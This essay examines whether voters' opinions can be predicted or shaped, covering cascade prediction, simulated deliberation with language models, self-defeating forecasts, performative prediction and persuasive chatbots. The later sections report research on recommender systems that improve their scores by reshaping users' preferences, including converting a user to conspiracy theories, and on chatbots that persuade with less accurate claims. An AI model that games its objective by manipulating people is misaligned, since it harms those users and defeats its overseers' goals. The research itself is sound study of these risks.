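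A post's spread is easier to predict once it has begun. Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014), in *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, studied 150,572 Facebook photos that people had shared at least five times. They used the first five shares to predict whether a photo would reach ten, and were right 79.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These are accuracy rates, so they aren't directly comparable with a share of variance. Predicting whether a photo with 25 shares would reach 50 was easier still.

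The researchers also compared separate uploads of the same photo, which often spread by very different amounts. Given the early spread of ten such uploads, their model picked the one that would spread furthest 49.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Because the photos were identical, most of the information useful for prediction came from what happened after people posted them.

Much of that information is the speed at which an item gains its first followers. Shulman, Sharma and Cosley (2016), in *Predictability of Popularity*, made similar predictions for songs, books, photos and links on four websites, with up to 83% accuracy. When they compared only items that had gained their first followers equally quickly, accuracy fell below 65%. A campaign could use such a model to spot a damaging rumour early and decide whether to answer it, but the model would be much less help in writing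 a message that spreads.

### Arguments that nobody has made yet

An argument can also change votes because of what it says, however many people have already accepted it. The philosopher Karl Popper gave a reason to think that some of these changes are impossible to foresee. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, he reasoned as follows:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
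2. Nobody can use rational or scientific methods to predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theory of history that supports predictions as theoretical physics does.
5. Therefore historicism, his name for the attempt to find such a theory, fails.

If he was right, nobody could build the "psychohistory" of Isaac Asimov's fiction, which Jasny and Stone describe as a science in which computers forecast the rise and fall of empires.

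According to an article on Mises Wire, the second step is the key one. The usual defence of that step is the one already given for new arguments, that anyone who could describe a discovery in advance would already have made it.

Step 3 is too broad if it covers every kind of social prediction, but Popper did not mean it that broadly. In a passage that naimisha_forest quotes in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he accepted that economists, for example, can predict what will happen under certain conditions. He ruled out predicting historical developments only to the extent that they depend on new knowledge.

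The campaign can therefore still estimate how voters respond to types of argument. It might learn how they react to unexpected costs without knowing what the next one will be, just as an insurer sets prices without knowing which house will burn down. Research on group discussions suggests that such patterns may be found. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) cites one study in which statements backed by reasons changed more opinions, and another, of five small groups, in which people were influenced by those they respected rather than by their friends.

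The campaign could also have its staff or a language model write hundreds of objections to the bus plan and test them on voters. If an opponent later used one of them, the campaign would already know roughly how people react to it, even though it was new to the public. This is consistent with Popper's reasoning, because the campaign would have created the new knowledge instead of predicting it. The list might still omit the argument that matters, and the campaign would not know which argument its opponents would choose. A campaign with a system that is better at inventing arguments should be surprised less often, but perhaps not if its opponent has an equally good system.

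### What people conclude after discussion

Deliberative polls survey the same people before and after they study and discuss an issue, which shows how their opinions change when they hear arguments on several sides. The political scientist James Fishkin devised the method in the 1980s. *DeliberationBench* (2026) notes that participants can also question competing experts.

How much people's views change after discussion varies a good deal. In 2019 more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend discussing five national issues. Fishkin and colleagues reported that, compared with a control group, the participants changed their policy views substantially, and Democrats and Republicans moved closer together. In South Korea in 2017, a panel considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Among those who took a side, support for resuming was 57.0% at the start,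 59.3% after they had studied the issue and 59.2% after a three-day discussion. Because these figures exclude undecided panel members, they would not change if those members later took sides in the same proportions as everyone else.

Traditional mathematical models don't predict very well how opinions change during deliberation. In a standard model, people repeatedly move towards an average of each other's views until they all agree. *Beyond Polarization* reports that many models of this kind fail to explain the "opinion mixing" that occurs in real deliberation.

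### Simulated discussions

Language models can simulate discussions that look much more like real ones. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested whether these discussions also change opinions as real ones do. They built simulated citizens with six recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5, and had them debate Korean policy questions in groups of six for three rounds. Between 35% and 50% of the GPT-6 Sol agents changed sides. These agents also responded to each other more as the debate went on, according to ratings of the transcripts by two other models.

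The researchers then repeated the exercise with each agent seeing only its own earlier statements. With five of the six models, the groups ended with nearly the same balance of opinion, on average, as they had with discussion. Most of the changes in position therefore did not require discussion. When the researchers had the agents restate their starting positions, far fewer changed sides.

For a comparison with real people, Jang and colleagues simulated the Shin-Kori panel. They based 498 agents per model on the age, sex, province, occupation and party of people in the first survey. The table shows support for resuming construction among those who took a side:

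| Stage | Real panel | Six simulated panels |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 57.0% | 29–89% |
| After information | 59.3% | 34–63% |
| After discussion | 59.2% | 31–49% |

All six simulated panels ended up opposing construction, while the real panel supported it. Yet when asked directly, without a role to play, all six models correctly identified the real panel's recommendation. A forecast that discussion would change nothing would have been off by only 0.1 points at the last stage.

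The agents also gave too little weight to each other's arguments. In every model, fewer agents switched sides when an argument came from another participant than when the same argument had no named source. When the researchers labelled it as the agent's own earlier statement, 81–93% switched.

This was a hard test because the agents had only five facts about each person, and their debates were much thinner than three days with experts and moderators. Richer records might improve the agents' starting opinions, but a campaign could not assume that the agents would then influence each other as real voters do, and a convincing transcript would not show whether they did. The simulations may be more useful for finding arguments, since the agents produced varied reasons on both sides, although Jang and colleagues had no data to check whether real people would give the same reasons.

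### Simulating many histories

If chance events early on decide which way opinion goes, a campaign could simulate thousands of possible histories and count how often each result occurs. This would work very well for the urn with one ball of each colour. The campaign would learn that red has a 10% chance of ending up with more than 90% of the balls, but it could not predict which colour would win.

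Those probabilities are only as accurate as the model. If the urn instead began with 50 balls of each colour, red would have almost no chance of finishing above 90%. One history is often not enough to tell which model is right, since either urn could easily produce a final split of 55 to 45.

Forecasters can check their probabilities when they have many similar cases. Martin and colleagues describe an earlier model of Twitter whose predictions matched the average number of shares almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98, although it explained only about a third of the variance between individual posts. Anyone planning for thousands of posts could rely on the model, but elections provide far fewer cases.

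Running a language model more often would not reproduce the sensitivity to early opinions that Macy and colleagues found in people. On six of seven questions, Jang and colleagues' simulated groups ended up in about the same place whether they began all on one side, all on the other or evenly split. A campaign that ran thousands of these simulated discussions might therefore get a narrow range of results and mistake it for certainty.

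Good probability estimates are useful even though only one outcome will happen. Suppose a campaign faces a 30% chance that a false rumour about bus fares will spread widely. Preparing a reply costs $10,000 and would prevent $50,000 of damage, so it is worth doing whenever the chance is above 20%. If the rumour dies out, the campaign will have spent the money for nothing, but the decision will still have been sensible. The outcome won't show whether 30% was the right figure, so the campaign needs some other reason to trust it, such as the forecaster's record on similar rumours.

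Simulated histories can also show when an intervention would matter most. Adding one red ball to the urn at the start raises red's expected final share from 50% to 67%. Adding it after 100 evenly split draws raises the expected share by only half a percentage point. The campaign may therefore have the most influence early in the process, when it is least able to predict the result.

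## When people react to the prediction

Suppose the campaign's pollster privately expects candidate A to win 55% of the vote, and a newspaper prints the figure. Some of A's supporters decide she doesn't need their votes and stay home, while some of her opponent's supporters turn out to stop her. She gets 54%, so publishing the forecast made it wrong.

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that people's reactions to forecasts make economic forecasting impossible, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in their survey *Performative Prediction*. He thought any forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so invalidate itself, and that the same was true of forecasts about society in general.

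### Forecasts that allow for the reaction

Two papers answered him in 1954, one by Herbert Simon on election forecasts and one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani on prices. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which cannot affect the outcome, from public ones, which can. A forecaster who knows how people will react can adjust the forecast before publishing it.

Let x be the published forecast of A's vote share and R(x) the share she then gets. Suppose that

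R(x) = 0.55 − 0.2(x − 0.5)

She gets 55% if the newspaper predicts a tie, and each point above that costs her a fifth of a point:

| Published forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| 50% | 55% |
| 55% | 54% |
| 54% | 54.2% |
| 54.2% | 54.2% |

The last forecast is self-consistent, meaning it comes true after publication. Solving x = R(x) gives x = 0.65 ÷ 1.2, or about 54.2%.

Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani showed that a self-consistent forecast exists whenever R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump. The result can't be lower than a forecast of 0% or higher than a forecast of 100%. So as the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, the result starts at or above it and ends at or below it. Since the result never jumps, it must equal the forecast at some point.

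This proves that the right number exists, but to find it the forecaster would need to know how far people will believe her, as Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. If voters' doubts halved the reaction in the example, the self-consistent forecast would be 54.5%. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) adds that uncertainty about the reaction generally makes the most accurate forecast biased. If the coefficient is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 54.05%, slightly below the average result of 54.19%. A forecast closer to 50% provokes less of the reaction that she is unsure about.

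A situation can also have several self-consistent forecasts. Palacio-Vera contrasts people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, such as drivers avoiding traffic jams, with people who do the same, such as savers in a bank run. Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2006) found that prices in laboratory markets settled quickly when higher expectations pushed the price down, as in commodity markets. But when savers might run on a bank, a trusted official could predict either panic or calm and be right either way, so she would be choosing the outcome as much as predicting it.

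### When no published forecast is right

If the reaction does jump, there may be no self-consistent forecast. Suppose A's supporters relax whenever the newspaper forecasts 50% or more for her, so that she gets 48%, and rally whenever it forecasts less, so that she gets 52%. Then every forecast is wrong.

A newspaper that only names the winner can't be right if predicting that candidate A will win makes her lose, and predicting that she will lose makes her win. Publishing a probability might solve this. If the newspaper gives A a chance p of winning and her true chance becomes 0.8 − 0.6p, a forecast of 50% is correct. This works because her chance can change smoothly with the forecast, even though she still either wins or loses.

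In more complicated settings, continuous reactions do not always guarantee that a correct public prediction exists. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended the question to whole economies under uncertainty and found that, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

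### A voter who does the opposite

A single voter can prove a prediction of her own vote wrong much more easily than a prediction of the total. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, imagines someone whose main aim is to prove the predictor wrong. She must care more about surprising him than about the difference between her best and worst options. A voter who slightly prefers A might care that much about surprising him, but one who dreads B winning would not.

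If he tells her the prediction, she can simply do the opposite. Scriven claims that secrecy doesn't help either, provided that she knows everything the predictor knows and has time to work through it:

1. Suppose his information implies that she will choose A.
2. She has the same information, so she can work out that he predicts A.
3. She therefore chooses B.
4. So his information either implied something false or implied no prediction at all.

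Reversing the prediction doesn't help the predictor, because the chooser can work out the reversal too. "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not," Scriven writes. He accepts that something causes the choice and that other people might explain it afterwards.

Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, reply that Scriven's argument rests on a hidden premise that both people can finish their calculations. To work out what the other person will do, the predictor has to follow her attempt to work out his prediction, which itself depends on his reasoning about her. So the more one of them calculates, the more the other has to.

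Either the predictor or the chooser could have enough computing power to finish calculating against any given opponent, but it doesn't follow that both can finish against each other. If only the predictor finishes, the chooser hasn't worked out his prediction, so she can't set out to defy it, and he is right. If he doesn't finish, he has to guess, but with a more powerful computer he could have finished. Scriven's argument still fails if the chooser has unlimited time, because she might have to calculate for ever against a predictor who also has unlimited time.

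The reply seems right about secret predictions, and in practice the campaign has far more data and computing power than any voter. But the reply doesn't help a campaign that announces its prediction, because the voter then doesn't need to calculate anything.

### Choosing at random

Scriven also describes an easier way to avoid being predicted, which is to let a random device decide. With n equally likely options, the predictor will be right only one time in n.

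Game theorists study this with a game called matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails, and one of them, the matcher, wins a penny if the coins match and loses one if they differ. If his opponent shows heads 60% of the time, the matcher can show heads every time and win 60% of the rounds. The opponent can prevent the matcher from gaining an advantage only by choosing heads or tails at random with equal probability. This is an example of a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with fixed probabilities, and a player loses nothing by announcing that he uses it. Two campaigns face the same problem if one wants to hold its last rally in the same town as the other, and the other wants to be in a different town.

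People are bad at this without a coin. The online workers described earlier switched too often when they made up strings of coin flips, which made them slightly predictable. The best possible predictor could guess their last flip correctly at most 58% of the time. In matching pennies, that would put the matcher up to about 150 pennies ahead after 1,000 rounds. In *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001), Mark Walker and John Wooders found that top tennis players also switched sides too often for their serves to be random, although they won about equally often when serving to either side, as the theory requires.

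A voter who wants to be unpredictable should therefore toss a coin, though Lewis and Richardson note that this makes her only as unpredictable as the coin.

### Honest probabilities for defiant people

Suppose that every morning our voter reads a forecast of the chance that she will take the bus. She takes the bus if the forecast is below 50% and drives otherwise. Any number the forecaster publishes will be wrong by at least 50 percentage points, because once she reads it, her chance of taking the bus is either 100% or 0%.

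The forecaster can still be right on average. If he randomly forecasts either 49% or 51% each day, she will take the bus on about half the days. Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for other percentages. His forecasts are therefore well calibrated if we treat 49% and 51% as nearly the same.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can always become approximately calibrated, even within many groups of people at once, by learning from repeated outcomes and randomising among their past forecasting rules. People's reaction can be any function of the forecast, including one with sudden jumps. Quadrupling the number of observations roughly halves the proof's bound on the error.

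This answers Scriven's claim that a defiant person could falsify a forecast of how often she will do something just as easily as a forecast of a single choice. The claim is true if the forecaster commits to one number in advance. But Perdomo's forecaster revises his rule after every result, and the algorithms he uses stay calibrated even against an opponent who sees each forecast before acting.

But calibration isn't very useful here. Readers who take the bus forecasts at face value learn nothing about which days she will take the bus. Perdomo shows that calibrated forecasts can even have the largest error of any available forecast. For example, suppose that a person's chance of voting becomes whatever the published forecast is. Every forecast is then calibrated, but a forecast of 50% leaves the most uncertainty and so has the largest error, while a forecast of 100% would make the person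 certain to vote and have no error.

### Retraining a model on its own effects

A prediction can change the outcome even if the person it is about never hears it. Suppose a campaign uses software to predict who is unlikely to vote, then sends canvassers to those people. More of them vote, so the software appears to have underestimated their turnout. The campaign then retrains the software on the new data, which changes who gets a visit next time.

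Machine-learning researchers call this performative prediction, meaning a prediction that changes the outcome it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in the original *Performative Prediction*, describe it with three symbols:

- θ is the list of numbers that defines a model.
- D(θ) is the pattern of people and outcomes that results from using that model.
- ℓ(z; θ) is the loss, or penalty for the model's error on one case z.

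In each round of retraining, the campaign finds the model with the lowest average loss on the data that its previous model produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θₜ)

A model is stable if retraining gives back the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ ÷ β

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the model.
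- γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. A larger γ pins down the best model more firmly.
- β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the data or the model change.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ ÷ γ. In the election example, the model is the number x. With squared error, γ and β are both 2, so retraining converges if ε is below 1. The example used ε = 0.2, so each row of the table was five times closer to the answer than the row before.

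If the reaction were 1.2 instead, a newspaper that always published the previous result would go from 55% to 49%, then 56.2%, then 47.6%, with ever wider swings. A self-consistent forecast of about 52.3% still exists, but this method moves away from it. Moving only halfway towards each result would work, giving 55%, 52% and then 52.3%. (This assumes that voters react in the same way every time, which real electorates might not.)

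Finding a stable model is harder when there are many numbers to adjust. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that just beyond the convergence threshold, the task can be as hard as a class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. The same threshold may affect how well forecasters can state their uncertainty. According to *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026), the quantity that determines whether retraining converges also determines whether a model can give ranges that reliably contain the true outcome.

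Many real decisions also create jumps because they depend on a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites research on schools in Wisconsin, where students get extra help if their predicted chance of graduating is below a certain level. The actual chance of graduating jumps at that level.

Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by letting the system choose at random among several models. They start with any learning method whose long-run average loss is no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. A random choice among the models it has produced is then approximately stable, however people react.

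A's supporters, for example, relax when the forecast is at least 50% and rally when it is lower. A newspaper that always publishes the last result will therefore alternate between 48% and 52% and miss by four points each time. If it publishes the average of all past results, its forecasts will stay close to 50% and miss by about two points each time. No fixed number would have done better on the same results. Stability in this sense stops the forecasts from swinging but does not make them correct.

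### Stable models and optimal ones

Once people have reacted to a stable model, no other model has a lower loss on the resulting data. An optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is tested on the data that results from people's reactions to it. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the two can differ, and the same mathematics applies to voters.

Suppose that 60% of people without cars support new buses, and that publishing a forecast f of this group's support changes it to 0.6 + 0.2(f − 0.5). The higher the published forecast, the more people in the group support the buses.

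| Forecast | Actual support | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 62.5% (stable) | 62.5% | 0.2344 |
| 66.7% (optimal) | 63.3% | 0.2333 |

The optimal forecast is more than three points too high, but it has the lower error because it makes the group slightly more uniform and so easier to predict. A campaign that kept retraining would settle on 62.5% and would never learn from its data that a different forecast could do better. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the optimal model and the one retraining settles on are close together when people react weakly and the loss is well behaved. When people react strongly, a system scored on accuracy can improve its score by changing their behaviour.

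### How much do forecasts change elections?

According to Good Authority, some people blamed Hillary Clinton's loss in the 2016 US presidential election on forecasts that had given her a 70% to 99% chance of winning. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2021) reports experiments in which such forecasts made people more certain of the result, confused many of them and reduced turnout.

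The researchers' online summary, also called *Projecting confidence*, describes an experiment in which a national sample read about a hypothetical race. People who saw a candidate's chance of winning were much more certain of the outcome than people who saw the equivalent vote share with its margin of error. A small lead can mean a high chance of winning. For example, a candidate forecast to get 52% of the vote, with a standard error of two points, has an 84% chance of winning, and a reader who mistakes the 84% for a vote share will expect a landslide.

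The evidence on turnout is weaker because it comes from a behavioural economic game. Pew Research Center reports that very high or very low forecasts made people in the game less likely to vote. A game leaves out much of what gets people to the polls, such as habit, a sense of duty, canvassers and the other races on the ballot, so it can show that an effect is possible but not how large it would be in a real election.

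FiveThirtyEight, which had published one of the 2016 forecasts, discussed the research on its podcast. In *Response to FiveThirtyEight's Podcast about our paper*, posted on R-bloggers, the researchers acknowledge that they can't say definitively whether forecasts were decisive in 2016. They also quote Clinton, who said that people had apologised to her for not voting and explained that they had thought she didn't need them. Her account shows that some people gave this reason, but not how many did or whether they would otherwise have voted.

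Lower turnout doesn't necessarily change the winner either. Suppose A leads by 51% to 49%, and a confident forecast keeps 2% of her supporters and 1% of her opponent's at home. Her share falls to 50.7%, so she still wins. She would lose if nearly 5% of her supporters stayed at home and her opponent still lost only 1%.

Forecasts might also change whom people vote for, helping either the leader (a bandwagon effect) or the candidate who is behind (an underdog effect). *Are Polls and Probabilities Self-Fulfilling Prophecies?* calls the evidence on bandwagon effects from polls "surprisingly limited". Researchers have looked for them in old British elections in which districts voted on different days and later voters could know the earlier results. *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910* notes that it is still disputed which effect is more common.

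If researchers can't agree on the direction, the average effect on vote shares is probably small. Even the invented reaction of 0.2 in the first example changed the right forecast by less than a point, and polls often miss by more than that. The effect on turnout might matter more when forecasters are confident about a race that is actually close. If everyone knows a race is close, the published chances will be near 50%, and voters will have little reason to think they can stay at home.

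## Changing people so that they fit the prediction

A voter can ignore a published forecast more easily than she can ignore a feed that decides what she sees every day. Suppose a video app offers her a clip about buses and a clip about cookery each evening, and she picks the buses 60% of the time. If the app has no data that distinguish one evening from another, its best strategy is to predict buses every time, which is right 60% of the time. Now suppose the app shows her so many bus clips that she develops a taste for them and picks them 90% of the time. The same prediction is then right 90% of the time, although the app has no new information about what makes her choose.

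A preference shift is a change in what people want, caused by the system that serves or predicts them. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out that a system scored on predicting clicks can improve its score either by making better predictions or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict.

The app can raise its average accuracy even without changing anyone's tastes. Suppose it predicts half of its users correctly 90% of the time and the other half 60% of the time, for an average of 75%. If half of the less predictable users get bored and leave, the average rises to 80%, though everyone who stays is as predictable as before.

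### What long-run scoring rewards

Whether a system finds such shortcuts depends on how developers train it. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a simple task in which a program predicts two random numbers each round. Both numbers average zero, so the best prediction for each in any one round is zero. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes trivial to predict. If both numbers have a variance of 1, always predicting zero gives an average squared error of 2 per round, while a program that keeps using the shortcut can reduce this to about 1.25.

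Ordinary training didn't produce the trick, because it adjusts each prediction using the error from that round alone, and the benefit comes a round later. The researchers then kept the same scoring rule but added population-based training, which runs several copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Copies that used the trick had lower errors, so this procedure could spread it.

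In a simulated news service, recommenders trained in this second way changed users' interests sooner, faster and further. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving the programs between separate environments, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. That worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

Developers can also reward preference shifts more directly by training a recommender to maximise engagement over a long period. The recommender may then gain from changing a user's tastes today if the new tastes produce more clicks next month. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose preferences lay along a single line. A recommender trained on long-run engagement pushed those preferences towards one point on the line. A recommender trained only on immediate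 engagement did the same to a lesser degree, while preferences stayed more spread out under random recommendations.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that companies estimate such shifts from past data before they release a recommender, and penalise it for moving people's preferences far from where random recommendations would have left them. In the simulation, this penalty produced a recommender that kept users engaged but changed their preferences less. The penalty would also apply to some harmless changes, such as a user discovering a kind of music she is glad to know.

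Engagement and predictability are different measures, however. A user with a strong taste for bus clips may be more engaged and easier to predict, but someone who loves novelty may watch for hours and never watch the same sort of thing twice. A company paid for viewing time has no reason to make her predictable unless that makes her watch more.

### Whose preferences should count?

A system that can change what people want also makes it unclear what serving them means. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. The first one he sees scores −100 because he hates it, but it converts him, so each later one scores 100. The total is 0 after two rounds, 100 after three and 800 after ten. If showing him nothing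 scores 0, a system that maximises his total score over three or more rounds will therefore convert him.

A shorter planning period would remove the reward for converting Bob, but it would also remove the system's reason to avoid tactics such as clickbait, which attracts clicks immediately but reduces trust later. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of planning period removes every reward for influencing people.

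Judging everything by a person's original preferences doesn't work either. They describe a therapy chatbot that learns what a user wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It would keep encouraging those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find that each either permits influence that people may not want or makes the system too cautious to be useful. The strictest allows influence only if every version of the person, before and after, would prefer it to having no system at all. In Bob's case, that leaves the system with nothing to do. The same rule might also stop an assistant from teaching our voter about transport policy, since she could end up with views she would have disliked at the start.

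In all these examples and simulations, the researchers decided in advance how content changes people. The results show what a scoring rule would reward and that some training methods can find it, but not that any real platform has reshaped its users this way. Carroll and colleagues said in 2022 that the extent of undesirable influence in practice had yet to be measured. Experiments on real feeds have since measured part of it by testing whether changing what people see changes their politics.

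### Experiments on real feeds

In the first large experiments, changing people's social media feeds had no detectable effect on polarisation or other political attitudes. During the 2020 US presidential election, academics working with Meta changed the feeds of Facebook and Instagram users. In separate tests, they replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, removed reshared posts, and showed fewer posts from sources that shared the user's politics. The changes altered what people saw, and the chronological feed also reduced how much they used the platforms.

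Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, offer an explanation. If an algorithm changes people when they first use it, and the change lasts, then switching it off later will have no effect. Testing this requires people who don't already use the algorithm. In 2023 about a quarter of the researchers' sample of X users had chosen a chronological feed, so the researchers could switch the algorithm on for some people and off for others. They paid 4,965 American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. The table shows the changes in percentage points, compared with people who kept their original feed:

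| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | −7.4 | +0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

None of the changes in the last column could be distinguished from zero. Neither switch detectably changed which party people identified with or their affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly they feel towards their own party and the other one.

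The effects may last because of the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow those activists, so they would keep seeing such posts in a chronological feed too. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had been switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not.

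This is good evidence of a lasting influence, though the comparison between switching on and switching off is weaker than either result alone. People who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure, and only about 1,200 of them took part. The results also come from one platform in one summer, and the company can change its algorithm at any time. The results don't show why the algorithm favoured conservative posts. It might have favoured them because they got more engagement, without anyone intending to change users' politics.

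Two later experiments used browser extensions to rearrange feeds without the platforms' help. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) had a language model identify posts on X that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. They showed 1,256 users more or fewer of these posts for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. Affective polarisation changed by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

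In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. One alternative moved compassionate or curious posts up the feed, another did this and also moved insults and outrage down, and a third added news from reliable sources. The other two replaced political posts, one with posts that challenged stereotypes of the parties and the other with posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value.

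On average, the alternative feeds reduced affective polarisation by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap in warmth towards the two parties shrank by about 1.5 points out of 100, which Stray and colleagues compare with an average rise of 0.6 points a year over recent decades. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but about 20 seconds a day more on X, so a less divisive feed doesn't always reduce the time people spend on a platform. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and a full change to the platforms might have larger effects.

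Experiments like these change what a few users see while everyone else keeps posting as before. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people also learn from ranking which posts spread, and that this gradually changes what everyone writes. A test of individual feeds would miss most of that effect.

These experiments measured people's attitudes, not whether they had become easier to predict. They show that ranking can change people's politics a little, which is necessary for the shortcut that Krueger and colleagues describe, but not that a real platform has improved its predictions that way.

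### Chatbots that argue

A chatbot can influence people more directly by arguing with them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and better instructions by up to 27%. Both increased persuasion more than making the model larger or tailoring its arguments to the individual. A campaign may therefore not need an accurate digital twin of our voter to influence her. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

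In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues found that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris before the 2024 US election moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale of candidate support. In similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, the effects on opposing voters were closer to 10 points. US voters may have had firmer opinions because they already knew a lot about both candidates.

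Hackenburg and several of the same researchers then compared AI with skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the issues and prepared in advance. The table shows how much further each kind of persuader moved people than the control conversation did:

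| Persuader | Effect in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Online workers who did best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI, average of the first two studies | 13.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Most returned for the coaching, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

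The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount it wrote. It replied in under a second with almost 300 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limits also reduced the number of factual claims in its conversations from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims closely tracked how much people's views shifted. It hardly mattered whether the claims were true. People were almost as likely to suspect an accurate persuader of making things up as an inaccurate one.

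In another experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control conversation, and talking to professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers recontacted participants from the policy experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

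A campaign would also struggle to reproduce the experimental conditions. The participants had signed up for paid research and agreed to a long conversation, whereas most voters can leave the chat. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that how many people a message reaches may matter more than how persuasive it is. They measured agreement with policies, and a voter who moves 10 points on housing policy may still vote for the same party.

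### Persuaded people can be harder to predict

Moving the average opinion is not the same as making individuals predictable. A chatbot that raises our voter's chance of choosing candidate A by ten percentage points can make her either easier or harder to predict:

| Chance of choosing A | Best accuracy before | Best accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 60% rising to 70% | 60% | 70% |
| 40% rising to 50% | 60% | 50% |

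Persuasion makes people more predictable when it strengthens an existing leaning, but less predictable when it only weakens an opposing one. In the experiments, 48% of people who began by opposing a policy supported it after talking to Hackenburg and colleagues' AI. Before the conversation, anyone who had seen their first answers would have known that they all opposed the policy. Afterwards, guessing that any one of them still didn't support it would have been right only about half the time.

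In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, the algorithm raised the share of users who considered the investigations of Trump unacceptable from about 20% to 25%. A guess that any given user disagreed with that view would have been right about 80% of the time without the algorithm and 75% with it.

On a rating scale, persuasion may leave predictability unchanged. If a conversation adds ten points to everyone's rating of a candidate, people still differ from one another as much as before. A forecaster who knows about the shift can adjust for it, but her predictions of individuals will be no more accurate.

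To make people more predictable, a system has to reduce the differences between them or the variation in each person's choices. It could do this by strengthening habits, as in the video example, or by moving people who disagree towards the same view. A campaign usually has little reason to do either. It gains more from making a firm opponent undecided than from making a loyal supporter slightly more loyal, although only the second makes the vote easier to predict.

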